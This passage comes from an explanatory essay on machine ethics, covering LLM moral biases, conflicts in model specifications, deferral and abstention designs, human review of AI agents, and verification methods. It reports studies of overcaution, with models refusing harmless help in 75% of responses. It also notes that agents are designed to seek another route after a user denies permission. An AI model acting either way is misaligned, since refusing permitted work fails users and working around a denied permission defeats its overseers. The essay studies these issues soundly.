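Step-by-step reasoning halved how often models chose inaction in both versions, but it more than doubled how often they chose action in both, so the share of inconsistent pairs fell only from 36% to 28%. In Google's small Gemma 3 12B, for example, double inaction fell from 55% to 10%, while double action rose from 1% to 23%. Llama 3.1 70B, the most consistent model without step-by-step reasoning, fell from 84% consistent to 75%.

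The two prompts that backfired look like good advice for a person. Both made the model give a tentative answer before reasoning, and Lee and colleagues suggest that the later reasoning served to justify an early preference for inaction. Stating a principle first worked better on average, but it raised the rate of double inaction from 49% to 90% in the small Llama 3.1 8B. Because a prompt that helps one model can make another perform much worse, a designer has to test it on the model that will be used.

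Unlike Cheung and colleagues' experiments, this design cannot distinguish a bias toward the word "no" from a bias against acting, because "no" means inaction in both versions of every dilemma. The 30% is best read as a combined measure of the two biases.

It also comes from dilemmas selected to be difficult. Lee and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini answer as five kinds of moral theorist, and kept the dilemmas in which at least two theorists consistently wanted opposite outcomes. On a random sample from the full pool of 657, double inaction averaged about 17%. So the models were less consistent where the theorists disagreed, which is a useful warning even though the theorists were a prompted model rather than real philosophers. The finding that double inaction rises with the amount of disagreement is weaker than it looks, because Lee and colleagues measured disagreement by the number of different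 answer pairs the theorists gave. Only two pairs are consistent, so any dilemma with three must include a theorist who was inconsistent.

A utilitarian must consider it a mistake to answer no twice, since the deer's suffering counts the same in both versions. But some deontologists hold that doing harm is worse than allowing it, and someone might also think that the driver should neither order the killing nor prevent it. On those views, inaction in both versions is principled, and calling it a bias assumes they are wrong. Lee and colleagues say their measure does not imply that action or inaction is morally better. In the roommate case, however, leaving the call and staying on it are the only options, so a model that rejects both contradicts itself whichever moral theory it follows.

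### Verdicts that contradict the stated principles

A model can also give consistent answers that break its developers' written principles. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for cases where those principles conflict. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, then had language models write requests in which the two values in a pair conflict. In one request, a user with a board meeting in 30 minutes wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will definitely halve IT costs. The user wants no caveats, but adding one may serve the business.

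After filtering, they had more than 410,000 requests. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered them, and another model scored each answer on each of the two values, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it). They measured disagreement on a request as the standard deviation of the twelve scores, using whichever value divided the models more. In a more varied set of 300,000 requests, the models disagreed substantially on over 70,000.

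Five of the twelve models were OpenAI models trained to follow the same Model Spec. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged by majority vote whether these five had complied. Counting ambiguous answers as failures, all five models failed on 1.1% of requests in a random sample. The rate was 5.1% on requests where the five disagreed strongly with one another, and within that group it rose from 0.7% where disagreement was lowest to 9.7% where it was highest.

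Zhang and colleagues take these joint failures as a sign of faults in the Spec, because if five very different answers all break the rules, perhaps no answer could satisfy them. When they read the requests, they found principles that contradict each other and wording open to several interpretations. The joint failures alone are less conclusive, because models from one company share much of their training and might therefore make the same mistakes.

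The judges also often disagreed. Any two of them agreed about 70% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa for all three was 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If one judge's objection is enough to count an answer as a failure, the failure rate rises from 9.7% to 49.4%. Even a breach, in the sense used earlier, is therefore hard to detect when the instructions are in ordinary language, because competent readers can disagree about whether a model followed them.

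Telling a model to follow one named theory removes the conflict between principles, but the model may still apply the theory badly. The *MoReBench* test (2025) grades reasoning instead of verdicts. A group of 53 moral philosophers and other people with relevant experience wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 scenarios. The criteria include naming a person whose interests are at stake and explaining why one duty outweighs another. Each has a weight from −3 to +3, and a language model checks which criteria a piece of reasoning meets. A philosopher can score well arguing for either conclusion, and in a trial with 30 cases, strong arguments for opposite conclusions averaged 0.53 and 0.55.

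In a separate set of 150 scenarios, the models had to reason within one of five theories. They averaged 65.9% on Kantian deontology and 64.8% on utilitarianism, but only 58.0% on virtue ethics and 56.7% on contractarianism, which derives moral rules from what self-interested people would agree to. The gaps between models were larger. On virtue ethics, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 27.9% and Qwen3-235B scored 74.7%. A hospital robot told to follow virtue ethics might therefore reason within its theory much less well than one told to follow Kantian deontology, depending on the model. Even a high score does not show that a model's verdict follows the theory, because the model can discuss every Kantian consideration and still recommend lying.

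It is unclear whether more reasoning brings verdicts closer to the stated principles, because neither project compared the same model's compliance with more and less time. *MoReBench* offers a hint, since longer reasoning earned more points, but this is hard to interpret because longer reasoning also had more chances to mention something on the list. In several model families, the smallest model scored highest, possibly because it wrote out steps that larger models left implicit. After a correction for length, the largest model scored highest in four of the five families whose models could be clearly ranked by size.

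### Confident answers to contested questions

*Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* put two standard dilemmas to two OpenAI models 1,000 times each. In the first, the user asks whether to pull a lever that diverts a trolley. In the second, the footbridge dilemma, the user asks whether to push a man. The models were GPT-4o, which answers straight away, and o1-mini, an early model trained to reason first.

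| | Yes | No | No clear answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley, GPT-4o | 41.5% | 30.7% | 26.1% | 1.7% |
| Trolley, o1-mini | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o | 0.0% | 89.0% | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| Footbridge, o1-mini | 40.1% | 19.4% | 7.4% | 33.1% |

In the trolley problem, the reasoning model dropped nearly all the answers that dwelt on how hard the choice was. This is an improvement if those answers were evasions, but a loss if they told the user that thoughtful people disagree. In the footbridge problem, o1-mini's answers varied, and about two in five advised pushing the man. Someone who asked only once could get a firm answer without learning that the model might give a different one in the next conversation.

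The two models differed in more than reasoning, so these figures can't isolate its effect. But they count against the idea that a model will become more modest about contested questions if it thinks longer, since the model that reasoned more was less modest about the trolley problem.

Where the written principles left room for interpretation, Zhang and colleagues found that Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first and Gemini models emotional depth, while OpenAI's models and Grok tended to favour efficiency. Someone who asks a single chatbot about the woman's tablet gets an answer that reflects one company's priorities, usually with no sign that a rival's model would rank them differently. If models are also wrong about what people outside the West think, as in the study Dolan reported, they will sometimes fail to identify a question as contested.

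Some of the certainty that models show in published results comes from the experimenters' instructions. Lee and colleagues told their models not to refuse, abstain or hedge. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* asked ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet again to choose whenever they replied that they had no moral preferences. Forcing a choice lets researchers compare models with people who filled in the same questionnaire, but it can't show whether a model would have admitted doubt.

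Hedging also has drawbacks. *MoReBench* gave Claude Opus 4.1's reasoning 32.3% for helping someone towards a decision, against 67.6% for GPT-5, partly because the Claude models often stopped at a balanced analysis and a "nuanced compromise". A nurse who has to decide tonight gets little from a list of considerations. She could use a recommendation and the point on which people would dispute it, but none of these experiments measures how often models provide both.

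### Reasons that don't drive the choice

Modern models often write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning might only justify a choice that the wording of the question had already determined.

One of Lee and colleagues' dilemmas shows how reasons ought to guide decisions. A doctor's colleague is illegally giving free medicine to poor patients. When Llama 3.1 70B answered immediately, it chose not to report the colleague in one version and not to withdraw an already prepared report in the other. The patients would keep their medicine in the first version but probably lose it in the second. When the model reasoned first, it considered the harm to the patients in both versions. It then chose not to make the report and to withdraw the prepared one, so the patients would keep their medicine in both.

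A larger set of cases is less encouraging than that single example. Lee and colleagues examined 517 cases in which a model had chosen inaction in both versions when it answered at once. After step-by-step reasoning, 270 became consistent, 174 stayed the same, and 73 switched to action in both versions. The reasoning mentioned a moral principle, duty or similar idea in 61% of the cases that became consistent, 62% of those that switched to the opposite inconsistency, and 45% of those that didn't change. Appeals to principle were therefore more common when the answers changed, but they did not predict whether the new answers were more coherent.

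*MoReBench* compared the quality of 14 models' thinking with the quality of their final responses. The correlation was 0.21, or 0.47 when scores were corrected for length. With so few models, even the 0.47 could be chance (p = 0.08). Neither correlation is much evidence about causes, since a model's thinking and its response can both mention the right considerations and still reach different conclusions. For closed models such as GPT-5, the researchers also tended to have only a generated summary of the thinking.

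The strongest clue is that Lee and colleagues' prompts reduced double inaction when models reasoned before giving any answer, but increased it when they reasoned after a tentative answer. This fits the idea that reasons produced after a commitment mostly serve to defend it, but the experiment does not prove it, because the prompts also differed in what they asked the models to think about. To show that a reason drives a choice, a researcher would have to change only that reason and see whether the choice changes. Nobody has done this for moral decisions, so although more reasoning time produces more stated reasons, nobody knows how many of them affect the choice.

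### Human judges, real use and newer models

People show omission bias too, and psychologists documented it decades before language models were tested for it. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that many human biases are useful shortcuts, so developers have to decide which ones a model should keep. A preference for inaction may well suit an adviser that knows only what a stranger has typed, which is a reasonable defence of some omission bias. That defence does not extend to the yes–no bias, which was far smaller in people and has no obvious use.

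Another objection is that real decisions differ from these tests. A written dilemma contains only the relevant facts, whereas the tablet robot has to detect for itself that the woman seems dizzy. Zhang and colleagues designed their requests to force conflicts, so the failure rates they measured do not estimate how often models fail in ordinary use. Maximilian Maier, one of the researchers behind the yes–no findings, told Dolan that the work did not examine whether biased advice changes what people do.

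Deployment could make a wording effect worse in some products, though. People phrase their questions to a chatbot in many ways, so the resulting errors don't all go in the same direction. The tablet robot's software would send the model the same question every evening in every home that had the robot. If a programmer worded it as "Should I message the nurse?", a model biased towards "no" would leave too many patients without help. If the wording were "Is it all right to leave the nurse out of this?", the same bias would cause too many unwanted messages.

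Lee and colleagues also ran their basic test on five newer models. Double inaction averaged 17%, compared with 30% for the original eight. The five included Claude Sonnet 4.5 (18%), Grok 4.3 (12%) and GLM-4.6 (25%). However, the lowest score of all 13 models was 6%, for GPT-4o, an older model and one of the four in which Cheung and colleagues had found strong biases. The choice of dilemmas therefore appears to matter as much as the age of the model. Larger models also seem to do better than smaller ones in the same family, as they did in all three pairs that Lee and colleagues compared.

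Training can also improve some of a model's moral abilities and damage others. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* recalls that even minimal moral competence seemed out of reach for early systems until developers trained models to follow instructions. But chatbot fine-tuning seems to have given Llama 3.1 its two biases. Both can be true because a model may discuss a dilemma intelligently and still reverse its verdict when the question is reversed.

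Developers have since released successors to all of these models, so several results can't be assumed to hold for current systems. The 99.25% figure and the yes–no gaps come from tests of four models from 2024, and the trolley percentages from tests of two models of about the same age. The finding that reasoning halves double inaction may not apply to newer models either, because Lee and colleagues tried their reasoning prompts on the original eight models but not on the five they added later. Many current models reason at length by default, and the effect on them could be larger, smaller or reversed.

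The conflicts that Zhang and colleagues found are likely to last longer when they come from the specification rather than the model. If two principles in a specification require opposite acts, even a more capable model has to break one of them, and its training determines which one until the developer rewrites the specification.

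## Deferring, abstaining and narrowing the machine's task

A designer who distrusts every method of combining theories or opinions can try to keep the machine out of disputed decisions. The machine could do only what all credible theories permit, pass hard cases to a person, stick to tasks people agree on, or settle for an act that is good enough.

### Acting only where every theory permits

Zanetti (2023), in *What ought to be our response to moral uncertainty*, describes someone choosing between options A and B who would prefer A. One of her moral views permits both options and the other permits only B, so choosing B is permissible under both. A machine with a unanimity rule extends this to more theories by removing every option that any theory forbids and choosing among the rest. It needs no common scale for comparing the theories and need not know which one is correct.

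Limiting the machine to options that every theory permits may leave it with few. If five theories each permit 80% of the options and their verdicts are independent, all five permit 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With ten theories, the share is about 11%. The verdicts of moral theories are not independent, however, so the share for five theories could be anywhere from 80%, if they all forbid the same options, to zero, if each forbids a different fifth. Theories agree that pointless cruelty is wrong, which raises the share, but they disagree most in the hard cases, where the machine most needs an option.

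Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus (2021), in *Computer Says I Don't Know*, provide data that can illustrate this. They used a survey in which 99 Dutch car commuters each judged 16 transport schemes that raised or lowered car tax, travel time, serious injuries and deaths. Their statistical model sorted the commuters into three groups. About 14% cared only about lower tax, 65% wanted improvements in everything, and 22% cared mostly about shorter journeys. Their estimated weights imply that the groups would prefer 8, 5 and 5 of the schemes, respectively, to leaving things as they were. Only two schemes are on all three lists, though independent verdicts would leave fewer than one on average. (The paper's table of scores adds each group's leaning towards the status quo to every scheme. This doesn't affect the rankings, but it means that a score above zero does not show support.)

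One of the two remaining schemes improves everything. The other lowers tax, travel time and serious injuries but causes five more deaths a year. A unanimity rule would permit it, because no group on the list cares enough about those deaths to object.

A longer list of theories would cover more concerns, but it would also give more theories a veto, however low their credence. This resembles fanaticism in that a theory with very low credence can determine the decision, but here it can do so without assigning huge values to outcomes. For example, a theory opposed to all technology would forbid the tablet robot from doing anything. Designers can require a minimum credence, but then a widely held theory could lose its veto if someone divided it into several versions, each below the minimum.

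If no option remains, the machine can fall back on doing nothing. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* describes a design by Wiegel and van den Berg in which the machine does not act if no action satisfies its moral constraints. The survey also reports that some researchers would not let machines act autonomously at all where people disagree about the right act, but notes that deciding not to act has a moral dimension too, as in the difference between active and passive euthanasia. People also lose whatever good the machine would have done. Under some theories, doing nothing is wrong when the woman's health is at serious risk, so a unanimity rule applied consistently would have to cover doing nothing as well and might forbid it. A designer who exempts doing nothing from the rule is siding with the theories under which allowing harm is less serious than causing it.

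*Blind Refusal* (2026) measured one downside of abstaining by asking language models for help getting around unjust, absurd or illegitimate rules. Models from seven families declined to help in 75% of their responses, even when the request had no dangerous use and the model had discussed what was wrong with the rule. The cases were synthetic, so the figure is not a rate for everyday use. But refusing does not help a person facing an unjust rule, even if it looks cautious to the developer.

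### Recognising a contested case

A machine that passes contested cases to a person has to recognise them first. Martinho and colleagues built a system that always chooses, by averaging the three groups' scores, weighted by group size. Their data could still be used to detect contested cases. The scheme that improves everything ranks first for all three groups. The scheme that lowers tax and travel time but raises injuries and deaths ranks fifth for the group that wants short journeys, seventh for the group that wants low tax, and thirteenth for the largest group. The standard deviation of these ranks is 3.4, the joint highest of any scheme. A machine could ask a person whenever this standard deviation exceeded a set limit.

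The limit is hard to set. The correlations between the groups' rankings imply that they disagree on 46 of the 120 possible pairs of schemes, so a machine that asked about every disagreement would ask about 38% of the pairs. Martinho and colleagues instead compared their three-group system with one that used a single set of preferences for everyone, and the two chose differently in only 85 of 5,000 randomly generated pairs. That comparison would detect disagreement poorly, because two averages can agree while the groups behind them disagree. Neither method could flag a scheme that only cyclists would object to, since everyone in the survey commuted by car.

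Language models have no such list of groups to compare. A designer might instead ask a model the same question many times and treat mixed answers as a warning. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested how well repeated answers match human disagreement. They asked each model about 1,618 real dilemmas from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, repeating each dilemma as many times as people had judged it. Where people largely agreed, the models' verdicts had a similar split. Where people were almost evenly divided, the share of verdicts calling the behaviour acceptable differed from the human share by about 34 percentage points for OpenAI's models and 30 for a mixed panel of models. If people are split 50–50, a gap of 34 points means the model gives the same verdict 84% of the time. Consistent answers are therefore weak evidence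 that people agree on a question.

Giving models an explicit option not to choose did not help much either. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, asked people and models which of two patients should receive a kidney, and let them flip a coin instead of choosing. The models rarely did so, and rewording the option as "I need more information" made little difference. The researchers then fine-tuned four open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. The models began to choose the coin, but more than 60% of their indecisive answers came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had been undecided. Some of these errors were probably unavoidable, because the models had to predict individual answers and people are not always consistent. But a machine that asks for help at about the right rate but in the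 wrong cases wastes its reviewers' time and still decides most of the hard cases alone. Newer models may do better than those in either experiment.

### The people who review the cases

Deferring can itself be the act in dispute. If the tablet robot asks the woman's nurse whether to respect her refusal, it has already told the nurse that she refused. It could ask a stranger without naming her, but the stranger would not know that she is usually sensible about her medicines. The firefighter robot's problem is delay, because the human firefighters are five minutes away and someone may die while it waits.

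Reviewers can also have too many cases. Suppose one nurse covers 200 homes, and the robot in each home sends her two questions between eight and ten in the evening. She would have 18 seconds to answer each question.

Software users already face something similar when AI agents ask permission to act on their computers. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. The reports cover only problems, so they can't show how often review works. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described growing less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping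 review when they were rushed. The paper also points out that agents are designed to look for another route when a user denies permission. A robot forbidden to message the nurse might therefore call the woman's daughter, unless the reviewer had made clear that nobody was to be told.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests checking whether reviewers spend less time on each case while approving the same share. It also suggests moving reviewers between tasks and having them regularly work without AI, so that they keep the skills to spot mistakes. These measures are sensible, but they take staff time, which organizations often buy the machine to save.

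A reviewer with enough time may still trust the machine too much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found that recommendations made people more likely to say yes on the same evidence, and that experts were as susceptible as novices. The usual measures of performance did not reveal the change. A robot that says "I recommend messaging the nurse. Do you approve?" may therefore get a different answer from one that reports two refusals and asks what to do.

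*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found excessive trust in automation and four that did not. But the effect was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own work, and many of the stronger results came from paid online participants with little reason to check carefully. An experienced nurse may well catch more bad suggestions than those participants did, even if a recommendation still makes her more inclined to agree.

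Reviewers also bring their own moral views. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in courts, reports that judges given a risk assessment tool followed its recommendations 70% of the time. Some departures from algorithmic advice may reflect racial bias, but one group of judges did better than the algorithm. Researchers can identify such judges when a later event, such as a new offence, shows whether a prediction was right, but no later event can show whether a nurse was right to respect the woman's refusal. If six of the ten nurses on the rota would respect it and four would override it, her treatment depends on who is working that evening. The hospital could give all ten the same policy, but it would then be settling the disputed question itself.

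Deferral still has value in these cases because a named nurse who has more than 18 seconds can explain her decision to the woman, listen to her objections and reconsider.

### Keeping to agreed tasks

Choosing the machine's job carefully can also reduce the number of contested cases. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* found that almost three quarters of the systems it surveyed were not designed for a particular field. It recommends designing systems for particular fields and testing them on typical cases where experts in the field agree on the answer. This makes testing easier, and machines seem more reliable where people agree. When one patient in the kidney experiments was better placed on every attribute, people usually agreed more than 90% of the time, and the models made the same choice. But the models often departed from the majority when each patient was better placed on some attributes.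 Both kinds of case arise in kidney allocation, so restricting a machine to that field would not keep it away from contested cases.

A machine limited to uncontroversial tasks can still face a moral conflict, because the conflict can come from events around it rather than from the task. Suppose designers restrict a care robot to vacuuming and carrying laundry because these tasks seem uncontroversial, and forbid it to enter an occupied bathroom. One morning the bathroom door has been shut for 50 minutes, the water is running, and the woman who lives there does not answer when the robot speaks to her. Opening the door could intrude on her privacy, but leaving it shut could leave her injured on the floor without help.

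They could keep the robot strictly to its job, and it would go on vacuuming outside the door. Or they could add a rule for emergencies, but they would then have to decide how long a silence justifies going in. The robot would have to weigh privacy against safety, which is the kind of decision the narrow job was meant to avoid. Asking the woman in advance would help, and she might say that the robot should knock twice and open the door after ten minutes. That agreement would not cover a visitor using the bathroom, or a later period when dementia had changed what she understood or wanted.

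Narrowing the job still makes such conflicts rarer. If one task in a thousand leads to a conflict, a robot that does ten tasks a day faces one about every three months. But 10,000 such robots would face about 100 conflicts a day, and the company would need a plan for them.

*Implementations in Machine Ethics* also suggests building machines that support decisions instead of making them. Such a machine might summarise the facts, list the possible actions or recommend one. A person still makes the final choice, but a recommendation can influence that person in the ways already described.

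### Settling for good enough

A machine can also satisfice, in Simon's sense, by taking the first act that meets a set standard. This saves time and can prevent the hesitation that Winfield's robot showed between two "humans" in danger. If either rescue is good enough, the robot can choose the first one it finds, as long as it does not reconsider at every step.

Someone has to choose the standard, and that choice can determine what the robot does. In the earlier example, accepting the woman's refusal scores −2 under consequentialism and 0 under deontology, while messaging the nurse scores −1.5 and −5. If the robot requires at least −1.75 on the consequentialist scale, only messaging passes. If it requires at least −1 on the deontological scale, only accepting passes. With a consequentialist standard of −2.5, both acts pass and the robot takes whichever it considers first, so whether it messages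 the nurse depends on the order in which a programmer listed the options.

Consequentialists can set the standard in a principled way, by stopping the search when the expected improvement is worth less than the time it would take. But a deontologist does not think that violating someone's rights becomes acceptable because finding an alternative would take too long.

The robot could instead require an act to be good enough on every theory, which is a unanimity rule with adjustable standards. If an act must score at least −2.5 on consequentialism and −1 on deontology, accepting the refusal is the only one that passes. Raising the consequentialist standard to −1.75 rules out every act. Looser standards let more acts pass: if 95% of acts met the standard for each of five independent theories, instead of 80%, about 77% would meet all five. But someone has to decide how far to loosen each standard,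 and without a common scale, they can't tell whether they have loosened two standards equally.

The woman has a better claim than any theory's supporters to set the standard for decisions about her own care. She could tell the robot how much risk she accepts before it contacts anyone, and revise that limit when her health changes. Her answer would carry less weight if she had left the gas on in a block of flats, because her neighbours would also be at risk and might set the limit much lower.

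## Methods for finding and ranking moral failures

Before a hospital puts the tablet robot in people's homes, it will want to know how the robot could fail and which faults to fix first. Engineers can prove properties of the robot's decision rule, check its program exhaustively, test the robot, or have a team search for hazards.

### Proving properties of a decision rule

Someone who knows a machine's rule for combining theories can prove facts about its choices. For example, a machine that maximises expected choiceworthiness never picks act B if every theory scores another available act, A, higher. The machine multiplies each theory's score for an act by its credence in that theory and adds the results, so A gets the higher total for any number of theories and any finite scores. Testing gives weaker assurance, because 1,000 random tests have about a 37% chance of all missing a fault that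 affects one case in 1,000.

The theorems on fanaticism are proofs of this kind, but they only show whether a rule is fanatical. A designer may also want to know how much influence a theory can have. If a machine rescales each theory's scores to run from 0 for its worst option to 1 for its best, a theory with credence c can change the gap between two options by at most c. In the firefighter robot's case, utilitarianism puts the left room ahead by 0.99, so a deontological theory with a credence of 0.01 cannot reverse the choice.

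That proof covers only the limit on influence. With the trolley scores used earlier and credences of 0.6 and 0.4, a machine using this rescaling diverts the trolley when its only other option is to do nothing. If it can also trigger the "doomsday", which both theories rank last, diverting scores 0.96 and doing nothing scores 0.98, so it does nothing. A designer who had proved the limit might not think to check whether adding such an option changes the machine's choice. A proof about the rule also cannot show that the machine's inputs are right. If the robot wrongly believes that the left room is empty, a sound rule will still send it to the wrong place.

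### Checking every state of a program

Model checking applies to a program instead of a formula. The checker starts from the program's initial state and follows every possible step until it finds no new states. Along the way, it checks a property that the engineers have written in logic. If the property fails, the checker can print the sequence of events that led to the failure.

In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield rewrote the consequence engine of the robot that tried to keep two "humans" out of a hole, so that the engine would run with a checker for Java programs. They also replaced the arena with a five-by-five grid that had the hole in its centre, because a checker cannot check the endless possible positions in a real room. At each step the robot could move to any square, and each "human" had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

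The checker confirmed that the robot always reached its goal. It could not confirm that the "humans" never fell in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the "human" it needed to reach. The researchers did prove that a "human" never fell in if the robot believed that this "human" was in danger and that it had a safe path there. A second checker, which calculates probabilities, found that one "human" never fell in and the other fell in about 72% of the time, because the robot's first move always took it to the same far corner. The failed proof was useful because it helped identify a specific design choice that could be changed.

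Dennis, Fisher and Winfield also checked the consequence engine by itself. They gave it four unnamed actions, each of which might or might not put a human in the hole, put the robot in the hole, make a human collide with something or make the robot collide with something. The checker covered all 2¹⁶ (65,536) combinations and proved that the engine chose an action that put a human in the hole only when every other action did so too. With ten actions and ten possible outcomes, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, about 10³⁰. Checkers can sometimes treat many cases as one, but this growth still limits what they can handle.

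The proof shows that the engine won't violate its own priorities if its predictions are right. The engine simulates only one action at a time, so it can't detect when a harmless move will leave it with only bad options. It also treats an outcome as equally bad in every context, which Dennis, Fisher and Winfield thought would be too simple for robots in the home, where privacy and the need to report a problem can conflict. The proof applies to the rewritten engine, which differed from the program that had controlled the physical robots.

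### A house that would not evacuate

A program can also follow its specification perfectly and do harm because the specification is wrong. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) describe a simulated smart home that had to respond to a fire at night. It could turn on the lights, try to evacuate the occupants, do both or neither. Dennis and Fisher expected it to do both, since the occupants could not find their way out in the dark.

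The house followed the doctrine of double effect, a principle from Catholic theology for acts with both good and bad consequences. Among other things, the doctrine forbids using a bad consequence as the means to a good one. The designers had given people's safety a value of +10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because lights use electricity. Turning on the lights and evacuating would have scored +9. But the plan used the lights, a bad consequence, as the means for people to see and leave, so the program ruled it out and did not evacuate the house.

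The plan also fails another of the conditions as Dennis and Fisher print them, which is that no intended consequence may have a negative value. The model gives the lights being on a negative value and lists it as an intended consequence of switching them on. Their proposed repair would address both problems by treating the use of electricity as a separate, later effect of the lights being on, so that the electricity use is no longer a means to anything.

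The smart home example is good evidence that a machine can act wrongly even when the people affected approve its explicit values, although some designers argue that such approval guarantees right conduct. Few people would object to counting electricity use as a small harm or safety as a large benefit, and most would not notice that together these values prevent an evacuation. Dennis and Fisher therefore recommend checking particular scenarios as well as the reasoning mechanism. They tried to verify that a fire in the smart home led to an evacuation, whatever else was true.

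The other example is an uncrewed aircraft that has to make an emergency landing. Its principles rank harm to people as worst, followed by harm to animals, damage to itself and damage to property. It may be able to land in an empty field, on an empty road, in a field with power lines or in a field containing people. A model checker went through every combination of available sites and confirmed that the aircraft used the road only when there was no empty field. But the power-line field might contain other aircraft, and the program records landing there only as a risk to property, so the proof would still succeed if someone were sitting in one of those aircraft.

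Researchers have since extended the range of properties they can express. *Formal Raising* (2026) describes a logic by Priya and Rao that combines obligation, permission and prohibition with statements about time. They use it to verify fairness and explainability. The paper itself proposes applying such checks throughout an AI system's development. Systems that learn from data are much harder to verify, and Dennis and Fisher accept that formal proofs about purely learned ethics may not yet be possible. A designer can still put a small, checkable program between a learned model and the robot's motors. That program could guarantee that the tablet drawer never opens twice in twelve hours, but not that a language model has correctly understood a refusal.

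### Rice's theorem

No test can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will ever behave badly. This follows from a theorem Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 about properties of what a program computes, as opposed to how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property.

No test can always tell whether a robot's program will ever hand out a double dose. Suppose such a test existed. For any ordinary program, such as one that searches for a number with some unusual feature, we could write a robot program that runs the search and hands out a double dose only when the search finishes. Testing the robot program would then tell us whether the search ever finishes, and the same method would work for any other program. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine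 this for all programs.

This argument doesn't rule out proving that a particular robot is safe. An engineer may be able to read its code and see that it locks the tablet drawer for twelve hours after each dose. The grid in the hole experiment had a limited number of states, so the checker was certain to finish. A general test can also be useful if it can return "unknown". It might approve only programs it can prove safe. This would reject some safe but complicated programs, but designers could then write simpler ones.

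Researchers disagree about how far the impossibility extends. Alfonseca and colleagues argued in 2021 that nobody can guarantee control over intelligent machines in general, because a method that did so would also solve Turing's problem. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, replies that Rice's theorem does not settle the matter for every trait, so deciding whether an arbitrary machine is moral is not necessarily impossible. He also allows that proofs may be possible for particular systems and traits. A hospital needs only this kind of proof, because it has one robot to check and can refuse to buy one whose program nobody can analyse. The hospital's harder problem, which Fox also raises, is that someone must first state exactly what the machine should do.

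### Testing without an agreed answer

The usual way to test a program is to compare its answers with the right ones. The Andersons applied this method to ethics by comparing a machine's choice with the one an ethicist would make. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) calls this an ethical Turing test. It works when ethicists agree, but when they disagree, a match shows only that the machine shares one ethicist's view.

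Testers can instead check whether two of the machine's answers are consistent. They change a detail that every theory treats as irrelevant and see whether the verdict changes, a technique that software engineers call metamorphic testing. For example, a tester might swap the firefighter robot's two rooms, so that the collapsed person is on the left, or list the rooms in a different order. If the robot now saves different people, it has a fault, and the tester can detect this without deciding whom it should have saved. The experiments that relabelled the options for language models used this method.

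The test is fair only if the changed detail is morally irrelevant. Testers can safely change the order of a list. The relevance of the age of the person on the floor is disputed, because a utilitarian who counts years of life would save a child before an 85-year-old, while others think age should make no difference. Theories also disagree about whether changing an act into an omission matters, as in the case of the injured deer. A tester should therefore record which theories treat each change as irrelevant. Even then, the test would miss consistent mistakes. For example, a robot that always went to the nearest room would pass every test that changed only people's names.

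A tester can find some of these mistakes by running each theory separately on the same case and comparing the results with the machine's verdict. If the firefighter robot stops in the hallway and both of its theories rank that last, it has failed whichever theory is correct. If it turns right, which only one of the theories supports, the tester reports a contested case. This method sorts cases quickly and needs no credences. But the theories usually all work from the same description of the case, so if that description leaves someone out, they can agree on an act that abandons that person.

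A tester can find failures caused by limited reasoning by giving the same case to the machine's quick program and a slower, more thorough one, then calculating the regret from the quick program's choice. Both programs must use the same theory, so the test does not require knowing which theory is right. However, the result depends on how much deeper the slower program looks. For example, a program that looked twice as deep as the moderator that wrongly sanctioned the connector would have made the same mistake, so the tester would have found no regret. A tester can keep increasing the depth until the answers stop changing, but they might still change at a greater depth.

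### Looking for hazards before building

The methods described so far require a rule, program or machine to examine. Safety engineers also look for problems while a system is still being planned, using techniques from industries where it would be unacceptable to discover faults through accidents.

Failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, began as a US military procedure in 1949. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, set out its steps. A team lists everything that a system has to do, and then the ways in which each function could fail. For each failure, the team writes down its effect, its cause and how anyone would notice it. They score three things from 1 to 10 and multiply the scores to get a risk priority number:

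risk priority number = severity × occurrence × difficulty of detection.

The failures with the highest numbers get attention first, so the direction of the last scale matters. Rismani and colleagues describe it as running from least to most likely to be detected, but multiplying by those scores would rank the most obvious faults higher. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) avoids this by scoring the lack of detectability, from less than a 1 in 10,000 chance that a failure goes unnoticed to more than a 1 in 5 chance.

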